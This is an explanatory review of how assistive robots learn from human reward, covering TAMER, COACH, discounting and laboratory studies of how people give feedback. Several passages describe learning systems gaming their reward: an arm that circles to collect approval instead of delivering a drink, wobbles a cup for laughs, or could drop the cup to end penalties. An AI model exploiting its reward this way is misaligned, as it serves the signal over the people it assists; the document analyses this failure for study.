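# How assistive robots that learn from user feedback go wrong

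## How a robot learns from a person's reward, and who gives it in assistive care

Assistive robots help people who are old, ill or disabled with things they find hard to do alone. Some lift a spoon or fetch a bottle, while others prompt a patient through exercises without touching them. Many follow rules that an engineer wrote in advance, but some learn with use. In one method, a person watches the robot act and signals approval or disapproval, and software turns each signal into a number and uses it to adjust the robot's later behaviour. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call this method interactive shaping and the signals human reward. The teacher is the person who gives the reward, and the user is the person the robot assists. They may or may not be the same person.

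Learning from a person's reward is attractive in care because nobody has to program the robot's behaviour by hand. Akalin and Loutfi (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, point out that hand-written rules are laborious to maintain because users' needs and preferences change over time. But the software can learn what a user wants only from her signals, which may be misleading when she is tired, in pain or merely polite.

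### States, actions, reward and return

A robot arm on a wheelchair can learn to bring its user a drink through reinforcement learning, a family of methods by which a machine finds, through trial and error, the behaviour that earns the most reward. These methods divide the task into time steps. At each step, the software has a description of the situation, called the state, such as where the gripper is, whether it holds the cup, and how far the cup is from the user's mouth. The software then selects an action, such as reaching left, closing the gripper, tilting the cup or waiting. The action leads to a new state, and the software receives a number called the reward. The robot's rule for choosing an action in each state is called the policy.

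In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes the reward function beforehand, such as +1 when the cup reaches the lips and −1 for a spill. In interactive shaping, the reward function is instead in the teacher's mind, according to Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), and the software receives only the teacher's outward signals.

Fetching a drink takes many steps, and most of them are useful only because of what follows. Most algorithms therefore aim at the return, a sum of present and future reward:

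G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present action, r₁ is the reward for the next, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Suppose the robot will earn +1 four steps from now, when the cup reaches the user's lips, and nothing before then. At γ = 1, that reward adds 1 to the return. At γ = 0.9, it adds 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. At γ = 0, it adds nothing, because only the reward for the present action counts. Learning with γ at or near 0 is called myopic.

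How much a future reward counts depends on how long each step lasts as well as on γ. Pilarski and colleagues trained a simulated upper-arm prosthesis by human reward, using γ = 0.99 and steps of 5 milliseconds. Knox and Stone calculate that a reward one second away kept only about 0.134 of its value, even though a γ of 0.99 looks far-sighted.

### How TAMER works

The method that appears most often in this field is TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, based it on the claim that a person judging an action has already considered its consequences. If a user frowns as the gripper closes on the rim of a full cup, she has already taken into account the spill she expects. The software therefore doesn't need to add up future reward. It can treat each signal as a complete judgment of something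 the robot did a moment ago, and learn by predicting those judgments.

The verdict arrives late, because people need time to see, judge and press a button. TAMER handles the delay by spreading each signal over the robot's recent actions, in proportion to the probability that the teacher meant each one. Let f be the probability density of the teacher's delay. An action that began tᵢ seconds before the signal and ended tᵢ₋₁ seconds before it gets the credit

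cᵢ = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = tᵢ₋₁ to x = tᵢ,

and the credits sum to 1. Knox and Stone set f to zero below 0.2 seconds, on the assumption that nobody responds faster. For a physical robot called Nexi, Knox, Stone and Breazeal, in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, used a flat density between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds. Apply that to the drink arm. The user presses +1 when the arm has been tilting the cup for 0.4 seconds, and for the half second before the tilt the arm was carrying the cup towards her. The tilt covers a third of the window (0.2 to 0.4 seconds) and the carrying covers the other two thirds. The tilt therefore gets a reward of about 0.33 and the carrying about 0.67.

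The software next fits a model that predicts human reward from the state and the action. This is regression, which means predicting a number from examples, and TAMER leaves the type of model to the designer. In a linear model, the prediction is a weighted sum of features such as the cup's distance from the mouth. If the model predicted 0.2 for the carrying action and the credited reward is 0.67, the error is 0.47. With a step size of 0.1 and a single feature equal to 1, the prediction rises to about 0.25. Nexi's software used a different model, which averaged the rewards for an action over the k most similar recorded situations and shrank the rewards from less similar ones towards zero. It set k to the square root of the number of examples, rounded down, so with 100 examples of an action it averaged over ten. This was partly to limit the damage from any single mistaken press.

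When the teacher gives no signal, the 2009 algorithm does not update the model. She may have looked away, or stopped teaching because she is satisfied.

Finally, the robot compares the predicted rewards for every available action in the current state and takes the action with the highest. If the model predicts 0.6 for moving closer, 0.1 for waiting and −0.4 for tilting, the arm moves closer, and the loop starts again. Since only the ranking matters, the predictions can be wrong in size and still produce the right behaviour. A stray press changes what the arm does only if it changes which action has the highest prediction. The basic version does not try actions at random. The teacher moves the robot off a bad action by disapproving until another action has a higher predicted reward. This is usually enough, although Knox and Stone concede that it may not be when there are good actions the teacher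 does not know about.

This is reinforcement learning with γ = 0, and it makes more work for the teacher. The model can represent which action is right in each state, but not what the actions are for. If somebody leaves a vase in the arm's usual path, the arm has no goal from which to plan a detour, so the user has to teach the detour movement by movement. Knox and Stone call this micromanagement. With γ near 1, a reward for delivering the drink could in principle be enough for the arm to find its own way round the vase.

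TAMER relies on the teacher's feedback to account for an action's future consequences, but a particular teacher's feedback may not do so. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) considers feedback that reflects only the immediate payoff of each action, and concludes that TAMER then ends up with a bad policy.

A robot's body can also delay what the teacher sees. Knox and colleagues noticed that Nexi took a moment to start moving visibly after each change of action. A teacher rewards what she sees, so during that delay her reward can go to the wrong action. The researchers made turns last 2.5 seconds and other actions 1.5 seconds, which gave people enough time to target their reward.

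### Reward, advice, corrections and demonstrations

A person gives a reward to rate an action the robot has already taken, and gives advice, such as "use the blue cup", to tell the robot which action to take next. Broekens, in *Robot Learning from Feedback*, uses this difference in timing to separate feedback from guidance. A correction changes an action in progress, as when a carer pushes the cup a little lower. In a demonstration, the person does the task by remote control or with her own body, and the robot records what she did in each state so that it can imitate her. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) also discusses comparisons, in which a person sees two attempts and picks the better one.

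A demonstration carries far more information than a reward of +1, but the person giving it has to be able to do the task. A woman who needs the arm because she cannot lift a cup would probably struggle to show it how. To give reward, she only has to tell good service from bad. She may also see that an approach was clumsy without knowing why, in which case she can still give reward but not advice. Giving reward also takes very little physical ability. Knox and colleagues suggest that it could suit interfaces that read electrical activity from the muscles or the scalp, which can transmit only a little information at a time.

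Broekens warns that in practice teachers mix reward for past actions with hints about future ones, and that the two mean quite different things to a learning algorithm. For example, a user might smile as the gripper hovers over the right cup, meaning "yes, that one, go on". If the software records her smile as reward, it reinforces the hovering.

### Where the number comes from

The simplest source of reward is a deliberate rating. The teacher presses one of two buttons, worth +1 and −1, or says "good" or "bad". Knox and Stone told their teachers that they could give stronger feedback by pressing faster. But rating requires attention, and it also requires a working hand or voice, which many users of assistive robots do not have.

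Software can instead read reactions that the teacher shows anyway. Li and colleagues used facial expressions, and *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024) examines tone of voice. Recordings of brain activity could also be used. A designer may decide in advance how reactions convert to rewards, so that a smile always counts as +1 and a frown as −1. Li and colleagues instead trained a neural network to predict, from a teacher's face, whether the key she was pressing meant approval or disapproval. Either way, the reward is now a guess at what the teacher meant, and errors in that guess add to her own. For example, she may grimace because of a sore shoulder rather than the cup.

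Akalin and Loutfi describe robots whose reward depends on measured performance of a task by the robot, the person, or both. A therapy robot might score the repetitions a patient completes, and the drink arm might score the millilitres its user swallows. Strictly, this is not human reward, since no one judges or approves of anything. But it goes into the same kind of learning algorithm, and the person can still influence it by how she performs.

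### Which robots, and which teachers

*Physically Assistive Robots* (Nanavati, Ranganeni and Cakmak, 2023) divides assistive robots by how they help. Physically assistive robots help through physical interaction, while socially assistive robots help through social interaction. The physical group includes robots that feed or dress people, fetch objects, or replace or exercise limbs. It needs to be divided further because the person likely to teach the robot varies within the group.

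Users are the natural teachers for robotic arms and feeding devices, because they are there at every meal and only they know whether the spoon came too fast. But many of them have motor impairments, and if pressing a button is difficult, a carer may end up holding the remote. The carer can see whether the cup arrived but cannot feel the angle at which it touched the user's lip.

Prostheses and rehabilitation machines both attach to the body, but they probably have different teachers. The wearer of an artificial arm teaches it, because the wearer decides what its hand should grip. A machine that moves a weakened leg is part of a course of treatment, so its teacher is probably the therapist, who usually knows better than the patient what a good movement looks like. The patient's approval may even teach the machine the wrong movements, because useful exercise is often tiring.

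It is harder to say who gives the reward to a socially assistive robot. Research on these robots concentrates on people with autism, people with dementia and older adults, according to Nanavati and colleagues. *Use of Socially Assistive Robots in Physiotherapy* (2025) found them coaching, demonstrating exercises, monitoring patients and acting as peers, with patients ranging from three-year-olds to nursing-home residents over 85. A small child or a person with advanced dementia can hardly rate every prompt, so the reward is more likely to come from a therapist, the user's reactions or measured performance. Li and colleagues mention a tutoring robot for preschool children whose reward combined how happy and how engaged each child's face appeared to be.

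### The gap between what the robot maximises and what the teacher wants

A learning robot's algorithm maximises a quantity called the learning objective, such as the sum of future human reward. The task objective is what the teacher wants done. The algorithm is never given the task objective, and Knox and Stone insist on judging performance on the two separately, because a robot can do very well on its learning objective and badly on the task.

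They give the example of a trainer who wants a robot to come to her and rewards every action that fits that goal. The drink arm's user, who wants a drink, might likewise approve each movement of the cup towards her mouth. An arm that maximises the sum of future approval may collect more of it by never delivering the drink, if it can find a loop of movements that returns it to where it began with a net gain in approval (a positive reward cycle). Each of her signals is sincere in this case, and the fault is in how the algorithm adds them up.

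A second problem arises when someone other than the user teaches the robot, because the two may want different things. A carer with four more people to see may approve when the arm delivers a drink quickly, while the user would like to sip slowly. The arm can then do exactly what the carer wants and still serve the user poorly.

Feedback can also mislead the robot because of how people give it, or because the robot or a person alters it. These three kinds of failure need separate names.

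Feedback is inconsistent when a teacher rewards the same action in the same situation differently, even though what they want hasn't changed. For example, a user with a tremor may mean to press +1 and hit −1. Feedback can also appear inconsistent because the robot's description of the state is incomplete. A user might press +1 when the arm offers her a drink at noon, and −1 ten minutes later because she has had enough. If the arm's description of the state leaves out how much she has drunk, it records different rewards for the same action in the same state, although she made no mistake.

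A shifting signal changes its meaning or standard over time. For example, a user might approve any drink delivered without a spill in the first week, but by the third week approve only when the cup's handle faces her. Knox and Stone expected this in 2009, describing the teacher's reward function as probably a "moving target", though they had not tested the idea. Feedback is policy-dependent when it judges an action against how well the robot currently performs. Signals can also shift for reasons unrelated to the robot's progress, for example if an illness advances and the user starts to want smaller sips.

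A reward signal is gamed when the robot or a person exploits it so that it rises without serving the task objective any better. Suppose the arm gets its reward from the user's face, and one day it wobbles the cup and she laughs. The model now predicts a high reward for wobbling, so the arm wobbles the cup again, which doesn't bring her the drink any sooner. TAMER's ordinary rule of taking the action with the highest predicted reward is enough to cause this, without any intention to deceive. A person can also game the signal knowingly, as when a patient whose therapy robot counts repetitions makes half-movements to raise the count.

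Distinguishing these failures matters because a remedy for one can make another worse. Averaging over many signals reduces the effect of an accidental press, but it also makes the robot slower to respond when the user has changed her mind. Knox and Stone favour giving recent signals more weight because they think a teacher's standard changes during training. This helps the robot adapt sooner, but it also increases the effect of an accidental press. A gamed signal may be consistent, in which case neither adjustment corrects it.

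## What formal analysis predicts when approval is treated as reward

An arm that maximises the sum of its user's approval may never bring her the drink. Whether it does depends on the discount factor γ, how she reacts when the arm retreats, and what the software predicts will happen after delivery. A short calculation shows how these factors interact, and Knox and Stone tested the prediction with human teachers.

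### A loop that pays better than delivery

Suppose the cup is one step from the user's lips. She gives +1 for each step towards her and 0 for each step away, and delivery ends the episode. (An episode is one complete attempt at a task, and reward from the next attempt doesn't count towards it.) If the arm delivers, it earns 1 and nothing more. If it steps back and then forward, it is where it began, but it has earned another +1. Repeating these two movements forever earns 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, which gives a return of

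γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + … = γ/(1 − γ²).

At γ = 0.9 this comes to about 4.74, so cycling is worth nearly five times as much as delivering. At γ = 0.5 it comes to 0.67, so the arm delivers. A single detour earns +1 after a one-step delay and postpones delivery by two steps, so it is worth γ + γ², compared with 1 for delivering immediately. The detour is therefore better when γ exceeds (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.62, and if one detour is worth making, so is the next.

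The user can remove the advantage of cycling by punishing backward steps. If each backward step receives a reward of −p, the return from cycling is (γ − p)/(1 − γ²), which is at most 1 when p is at least γ + γ² − 1.

| γ | Return from cycling forever | Least punishment per backward step that removes the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | none needed |
| 0.7 | 1.37 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 4.74 | 0.71 |
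| 0.99 | 49.75 | 0.97 |
| 1 | infinite | 1 |

She could also give a bigger reward for delivery, but it would have to exceed the return from cycling. At γ = 0.99 she would need to press the button about 50 times when the cup arrived, and at γ = 1 no finite reward would be enough. Knox and Stone make the same point with a loop that averages 0.5 reward per step, which has a return of about 50 at γ = 0.99.

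This result holds even if the teacher is perfectly consistent and right about every step, as long as her rewards contain at least one positive reward cycle.

### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Engineers who write reward functions by hand have had this problem too. They often add small rewards for progress, known as shaping rewards, because a robot that earns something only at the end learns slowly. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to each move from s to the next state s′ the reward

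F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Potential is much like height on a hill, where any height gained going up is lost coming back down. The sum of the discounted additions over n steps includes each intermediate potential once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and leave γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). This depends on where the robot started and finished but not on its route. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term approaches zero as n grows. The additions then change every policy's total discounted reward by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so they can't change which policy is best.

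The drink arm example shows the cancellation. Let the potential be minus the number of steps to the user's lips, and let γ be 0.9. Delivering from one step away earns 0 − (−1) = 1. Stepping back earns 0.9 × (−2) − (−1) = −0.8, and stepping forward again earns 0.9 × (−1) − (−2) = 1.1. One loop is worth −0.8 + 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.19, and an endless series of loops is worth 0.19/(1 − 0.81) = 1. Cycling forever and delivering earn the same total, so any separate reward for delivery makes delivering the better choice.

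According to *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, the condition is also necessary unless the designer knows more about how the task works, because any other addition may make a worse policy look best. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number also doesn't change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known bugs in shaping to rewards that break the condition.

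Ordinary praise also violates the condition. No potential can rise by 1 when the cup approaches and stay the same when it retreats. To satisfy the condition, the user would have to penalize each retreat by as much as she rewarded the approach, adjusted for a discount factor she doesn't know. She may also praise how the robot acts, such as its smooth grip, which has nothing to do with the difference between two states.

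The theorem also concerns shaping added to a task reward that the designer has already written, and interactive shaping has no such reward. Even if the user managed to give purely potential-based praise, the arm would have no reason to prefer delivery to cycling, as the tie above shows, so she would still need to reward the delivery itself.

### Whether real teachers create such loops

People tend to praise more than they punish, which makes loops more common. Knox and Stone collected evidence of this tendency. In a study by Thomaz and Breazeal, 16 of 18 people gave more positive than negative signals during the first quarter of training, when the learner was usually at its worst. Knox and Stone also added up the rewards from 46 people who had taught TAMER agents to play Tetris or to solve mountain car, a standard problem. Forty-five had given more positive reward than negative, and the other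 had given equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris teachers were generous even though their agents couldn't clear ten lines in a game.

Knox and Stone then ran six experiments, two of them on recorded reward from mountain car, a problem in which a simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. Nineteen people had already trained a TAMER agent on this problem, and Knox and Stone turned each person's signals into a fixed model of that person's reward. A second algorithm, which could take later reward into account, learned from each model for 4,000 episodes at each of 15 values of γ. Episodes stopped after 400 steps if the car had not reached the top.

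All 19 models led to the worst possible final score at γ = 1, and 18 did at γ = 0.99. Yet under every model, the car received more reward per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. The researchers watched five of the cars at γ = 1 and saw each one repeat a circuit. They acknowledge that the evidence is weakened because the teachers had been responding to a myopic learner and might have rewarded a far-sighted one differently.

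A live experiment addressed that objection. Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk taught a simulated robot to find water on a grid of 30 squares, where the shortest route took 19 moves. The algorithm, VI-TAMER, learns a model of the teacher's reward as TAMER does but uses it to plan ahead. About 40 times per move, it recalculates the value of every square, which is the return it expects from there. Its behaviour is therefore close to the best possible for its learning objective, so if the robot fails at the task, the cause is probably the objective rather than the planning.

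Knox and Stone randomly assigned teachers to a γ of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1 and got 42 usable sessions. A session ended when the robot had reached the water five times or made 300 moves. Success fell as γ rose. Robots with γ = 0 reached the water all five times significantly more often than those with γ = 1 (p = 0.0006) or γ = 0.9 (p = 0.03). The difference between 0 and 0.7 could have been chance. This is roughly the pattern we would expect from the drink arm, since a mild punishment is enough to stop the arm cycling at γ = 0.7, although walking across a grid is a different task.

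Teachers did adapt their feedback to γ. Everybody at γ = 0 gave mainly positive reward, while most of those at γ = 0.99 or above gave mainly negative reward. One person at γ = 0.9 complained that the reward key did little and that "only [the punishment] key stroke worked". But adaptation was seldom enough, as 35 of the 42 reward models contained at least one loop with a net gain, which the robot would have circled forever at γ = 1. Half of the teachers who gave mainly negative reward had also created such a loop, presumably because the position of punishments along the route matters as well as their number.

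Knox and Stone's *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, an earlier account of the experiment, reports that 66.7% of teachers created a loop. The later article gives the same figure for teachers whose reward was mainly positive, so the two may have been confused. In both accounts, most teachers created a loop.

### Treating the task as continuing

In the worked example, delivery is unattractive because it ends the approval. The software can remove this penalty by treating the end of one attempt as the start of the next. Suppose the arm starts again at the far side of the table after each delivery, with another drink to bring. An arm that always moves towards the user then receives +1 at every step, for a return of 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, that is 10, compared with 4.74 for cycling.

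A general bias towards praise is also harmless in a task that never ends, at least in theory. If a user adds 0.3 to every reward out of friendliness, every policy's total rises by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. In an episodic task, however, the extra 0.3 favours policies that take longer to finish.

Knox and Stone repeated the grid experiment with this change and 107 usable sessions. Success no longer depended noticeably on γ as long as γ was below 1, and the γ = 0.99 group had the highest rate of full success. They describe this as the first case of successful non-myopic learning from human reward.

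Two further tests on the successful robots show the drawbacks of myopic learning. First, the researchers started each robot from ten different squares off the route it had learned. Of the 19 successful robots with γ = 0.99, 18 found the water from all ten, and robots trained at lower values did worse. (The groups may have visited those squares unequally during training, which complicates the comparison.) Second, the researchers blocked the shortest route two squares before the water. Nine of the 19 robots with γ = 0.99 found another way, as did one of 14 with γ = 0.9 and one of 12 with γ = 1, but none with γ below 0.9 did.

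A myopic robot never adds rewards up. This makes it safe from positive reward cycles, but it also means that its teacher has to micromanage it, which may be a serious burden for a user who tires easily. Nor can it discover a better method than the one its teacher has in mind, as a far-sighted robot in principle could.

### When the software updates nearby states first

VI-TAMER can recalculate every state because there are only 30. A real arm has far too many combinations of joint angles and cup positions for this, so practical algorithms mainly update the states the robot can reach soon. Knox and Stone tested the effect of this restriction with a version of their algorithm that simulated sequences of 40 moves from the robot's current square and updated only the squares along them. They kept the continuing task and left γ at 0.99.

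With local updates, the median robot first reached the water after 250 moves, compared with 70 with full updates. Knox and Stone again attribute this to the bias towards praise. Every square's value starts at zero. Because most reward is positive, squares that receive updates rise above zero, while squares the robot hasn't come near stay at zero. The robot therefore prefers familiar squares, and while it stays among them, the teacher can't reward moves near the water. A drink arm could get stuck in the same way above the table where it was first praised.

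Starting with higher values would push the robot to explore, but the researchers warn that too much exploration would go against the teacher's feedback and make the robot seem unable to learn. They left milder versions of the idea to later work.

Making the task continuing gave mixed results once updates were local. On the grid, it did not clearly improve overall performance. Robots that had found the shortest route relapsed less often in the continuing version (four of 11) than in the episodic one (seven of nine), but the difference could be chance. On the recorded mountain-car reward, it helped significantly at every γ from 0.3 upwards, by as much as 153 steps per episode at γ = 0.99. Performance was still best at γ = 0.7 and poor above 0.9.

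In the last experiment, the researchers added a pit that also ended the attempt and was closer to the start than the water. One crude way to avoid positive reward cycles is to make every reward negative, so that the robot hurries to finish. This works only if success is the only way to finish, and the pit added another. Similarly, a drink arm that loses a point at every step could end its losses soonest by dropping the cup.

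With the pit in place, the continuing task with full updates again did best on every measure, although not always by a clear margin. In the episodic version, the robots with local updates reached the water ten times more often than those with full updates (p = 0.04), probably because they were worse at finding the loops that accumulated reward. As Knox and Stone put it, "failing to achieve an undesirable objective can be better than achieving it". This result suggests that a stronger algorithm may not fix the problem.

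They advised using myopic learning in present applications and keeping non-myopic learning for research. The evidence comes from simulated tasks in which mostly anonymous online teachers gave feedback with two keys, so it is stronger evidence for the mechanism than for how often a bedside robot would get stuck.

### Praise that turns to criticism as the robot improves

The calculations so far treat the teacher's reward as fixed, so that the same action in the same state always earns the same amount on average. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this assumption by asking people on Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. Participants rated each step on a slider from −50 (punishment) to +50 (praise).

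The dog followed a script, whatever ratings it received. In the first two walks, some participants saw it misbehave by cutting across the green squares, some saw it take a safe but roundabout route, and some saw it take the ideal route. In the third and final walk, it always took the roundabout route. The researchers then compared ratings for the first step of that walk, which was the same for everyone.

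| Earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Roundabout | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Ideal | −10.8 | −18 |

People who had seen a bad dog tended to praise the step, while the other two groups tended to punish it, so the feedback was policy-dependent.

MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback with a quantity called the advantage. Let Q(s,a) be the return that the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its present policy. Let V(s) be the average of Q over the actions available in s, weighted by how often the policy chooses each one. The advantage is

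A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s),

or how much better the action is than what the robot usually does there.

Suppose the drink arm can present the cup in three ways: tilted so that it drips (Q = 2), upright with the handle turned away from the user (Q = 6), or upright with the handle towards her (Q = 9). At first the arm tilts the cup 90% of the time and turns the handle away 10% of the time, so V is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 6 = 2.4. Turning the handle away therefore has an advantage of 6 − 2.4 = +3.6 and earns praise. Some weeks later the arm turns the handle towards her 90% of the time and away 10% of the time, which raises V to 8.7. Turning the handle away now has an advantage of −2.7 because she has come to expect better, even though the drink is no worse than when it earned praise.

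Praise for the best action also declines. Turning the handle towards her has an advantage of only +0.3 at that stage, and 0 once the arm does it every time. MacGlashan and colleagues note that a robot with an optimal policy would receive only zero or negative feedback. A designer who saw approval falling in the log might conclude that the arm was getting worse.

The dog experiment supports the central idea but not the whole formula. If a dog always takes the roundabout route, taking it again has an advantage of zero, yet participants in this condition gave an average rating of −18.3. The formula also predicts the harshest ratings for a dog whose behavior has worsened from the ideal, which the data don't show. People were probably comparing the dog with the task they had been told to teach as well as with its own past behavior.

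### How COACH uses this feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm for such teachers and named it COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). It does not model the teacher's reward at all. It keeps a set of numbers θ that determine how likely the robot is to take each action, and after feedback f it changes them by

Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s,a)/π(s,a).

Here π(s,a) is the probability of the action the robot took, ∇π(s,a) is the direction in which a change to θ raises that probability fastest, and α is the step size. Dividing by π(s,a) corrects for common actions receiving feedback more often.

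For example, suppose the arm either tilts the cup or waits, and the probability π that it tilts is 1/(1 + e^−θ), where θ is a single number. The ratio ∇π/π is then 1 − π. At θ = 0 the arm tilts half the time. If α is 0.1, feedback of +1 after a tilt adds 0.05 to θ and raises the probability to about 0.51, while feedback of −1 lowers it to about 0.49. Any praise, however faint, makes the action it follows more likely, and silence leaves the probability unchanged.

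TAMER responds differently, because it treats each signal as a measurement of how much reward the action deserves. Suppose it predicts 5 for one action and 4 for another, and the teacher now gives the first action a mild +1. TAMER lowers its prediction for that action, perhaps to 3, so the teacher's praise makes the robot switch to the other action. Policy-dependent feedback produces this kind of fading approval, so this is a real risk for TAMER.

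MacGlashan and colleagues produced the effect on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Using many rapid rewards, they taught it to stay still when it saw a pink ball, and then to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When it saw both, it correctly stayed still, but a single reward for staying then made it drive forward.

For its main test, the team taught the TurtleBot five behaviours, such as following the ball and going back and forth between the ball and the cylinder. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, too fast for a teacher to judge each one. COACH therefore applied each signal to actions from about 0.2 seconds earlier and, with decreasing weight, to those before them. For the ordinary signals of +1 and −1, the weight was multiplied by 0.95 at each step, which reduced it to about a fifth after one second. For a special +4 signal the factor was 0.9999, so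 even actions a minute old kept more than 80% of the weight. This let the teacher use the ball to lead the robot to the cylinder and then reward the whole journey at once.

COACH learned all five behaviours, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simple ones and failed at the two that combined skills. It could not go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder because, after learning about the cylinder, it had forgotten part of what it had learned about the ball. It could not learn the journey to the cylinder because it has no way to apply one reward to a long series of past actions. The comparison shows that COACH can work on a physical robot with a noisy camera, but it is weak evidence about ordinary users, because the only teacher was one of the researchers, who deliberately used the strategies COACH was designed for. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent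 Human Feedback* (2019) later extended the method to learning from raw pixels in Minecraft.

### What each guarantee assumes about the teacher

COACH is mathematically guaranteed to reach a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve, if the teacher's feedback on average equals Q(s,a) minus an amount that is the same for every action in that state. Random mistakes in the feedback therefore slow learning but don't bias it. In the basic version, which credits only the latest action, feedback that is too positive by a constant amount does no lasting harm either, because the excess cancels out. Errors that favour one action over another do not cancel, as when a user who fears spills punishes every quick movement, including the useful ones.

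The teacher also has to know how the robot currently behaves. MacGlashan and colleagues admit that she would strictly need to "peer inside" it, but that in practice she estimates its policy by watching. A user who sees her robotic arm at every meal may do this well. A carer who takes over for a weekend hasn't seen how the arm usually behaves, and might praise a delivery that the user now considers careless.

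*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* examines what happens when a teacher gives feedback of a kind the algorithm isn't designed for. It considers a teacher who rates only an action's immediate payoff, one who gives 1 for the right action and 0 for any other, and one who reports the advantage. Besides TAMER and COACH, it covers Q-learning, a standard algorithm that adds up discounted future reward, and E-COACH, a variant of COACH that gives less weight to feedback later in an episode.

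| Algorithm | Immediate payoff | 1 if right, 0 if not | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | learns the best policy | learns the teacher's policy | usually works, no proof |
| TAMER | learns a bad policy | works if it tries enough actions | uncertain |
| COACH | may settle on a poor policy | may settle on a poor policy | reaches a local optimum |
| E-COACH | proof of convergence | proof of convergence | proof of convergence |

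COACH does badly in the first two columns because it ignores γ and behaves as if all future reward counted in full. In the paper's example, one route gives a reward of 4 at first and 10 later, while another gives 10 at once. The second route is better when γ is below 0.6, but COACH still chooses the first. It is unclear how much this matters in practice, since the paper also cites evidence from Ho and colleagues that people seldom base their feedback on immediate payoff alone.

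The entries for right-or-wrong feedback also depend on the task continuing indefinitely or the teacher continuing to approve after the robot reaches the goal. In the proof, a robot that always does what the teacher wants earns the endless series 1 + γ + γ² + …, and any mistake removes a term. The drink arm's user gives this kind of feedback, 1 for a step towards her and 0 for a step away, but her approval stops when the cup arrives. A wrong step therefore postpones the end of the series as well as removing a term, and if γ is above about 0.62, an arm that maximises the discounted sum does better by making the mistake.

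## Laboratory experiments on how people give feedback

The guarantees for TAMER and COACH hold only if a teacher's signals mean what the algorithm assumes. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, tested this with people who had no training in teaching robots. They built Sophie's Kitchen, a video game in which the player teaches a simulated robot to bake a cake. The robot moves between a shelf, a table and an oven, and it can pick up, put down and use objects such as eggs, a spoon and a bowl. The kitchen has about 10,000 states, and a serious mistake, such as putting the eggs in the oven, ends the attempt. The robot learned by Q-learning with γ = 0.75.

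Players could send the robot only rewards, not instructions. They dragged the mouse to give a reward between −1 and +1, either about the situation in general or about an object they clicked on. The learning algorithm ignored the choice of object, and the researchers recorded it only to find out what the players meant. Eighteen people played, and only one failed to teach the task, although a software error interrupted four sessions.

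### Guidance, encouragement and growing effort

The instructions described the rewards as feedback, but many players used them to show the robot what to do next. For eight players, fewer than half of the object rewards concerned the object the robot had just used. Fifteen of the 18 players rewarded the empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf in front of the robot. No correct sequence gives a reason to reward an empty bowl on the shelf, so these players were probably telling the robot to pick it up. Q-learning, however, credits the reward to the action the robot has just taken. Broekens warns about this mixing of feedback and guidance.

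Players also praised more than they punished. On average, 69.8% of a player's rewards were positive, and this bias was already present in the first quarter of training. Thomaz and colleagues suggest two explanations. Players may have wanted to encourage the robot, and several said in interviews that they thought it would learn better from praise. Or they may have given up on punishment because it seemed to do nothing, since a Q-learning robot doesn't visibly react to a single −1. To address the second cause, the researchers proposed that the robot undo its last action after a negative reward, for example by putting the spoon back down.

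The third observation was that players gave more feedback as the session went on, which surprised the researchers. Isbell and colleagues' 2001 work on Cobot, a software agent that learned from people's rewards, had led them to expect habituation, meaning that players would get used to teaching and give less feedback. Instead, the number of rewards per action averaged 0.77 and rose over the first three quarters of the session, until many players were giving about one reward per action or more. Players said they had made more effort once they realised their feedback was helping. This took time, because a Q-learning robot explores almost at random at first and shows what it has learned only when it starts again after a failure. Q-learning benefits more from early rewards than from late ones, so the extra effort came when it was less useful. Some of it was probably also wasted, because the software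 kept only the latest reward in each cycle.

By contrast, many players tried the object rewards early on, noticed that they made no difference, and stopped. How much feedback people gave therefore depended partly on whether they could see it working.

### Incentive or message

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, studied what people intend when they teach with rewards and punishments. For example, a parent who gives a toddler sweets for using the toilet might want the child to do it again to earn more sweets, or might mean the sweets as a sign that the child has done the right thing.

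The two intentions suit different learners. A learner that treats feedback as an incentive maximises the discounted sum of reward. One that treats it as a message tries to infer which policy the teacher has in mind. Ho and colleagues call this action-signalling and model it with Bayes' rule:

P(π* | h) ∝ P(π*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π*) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π*) × …

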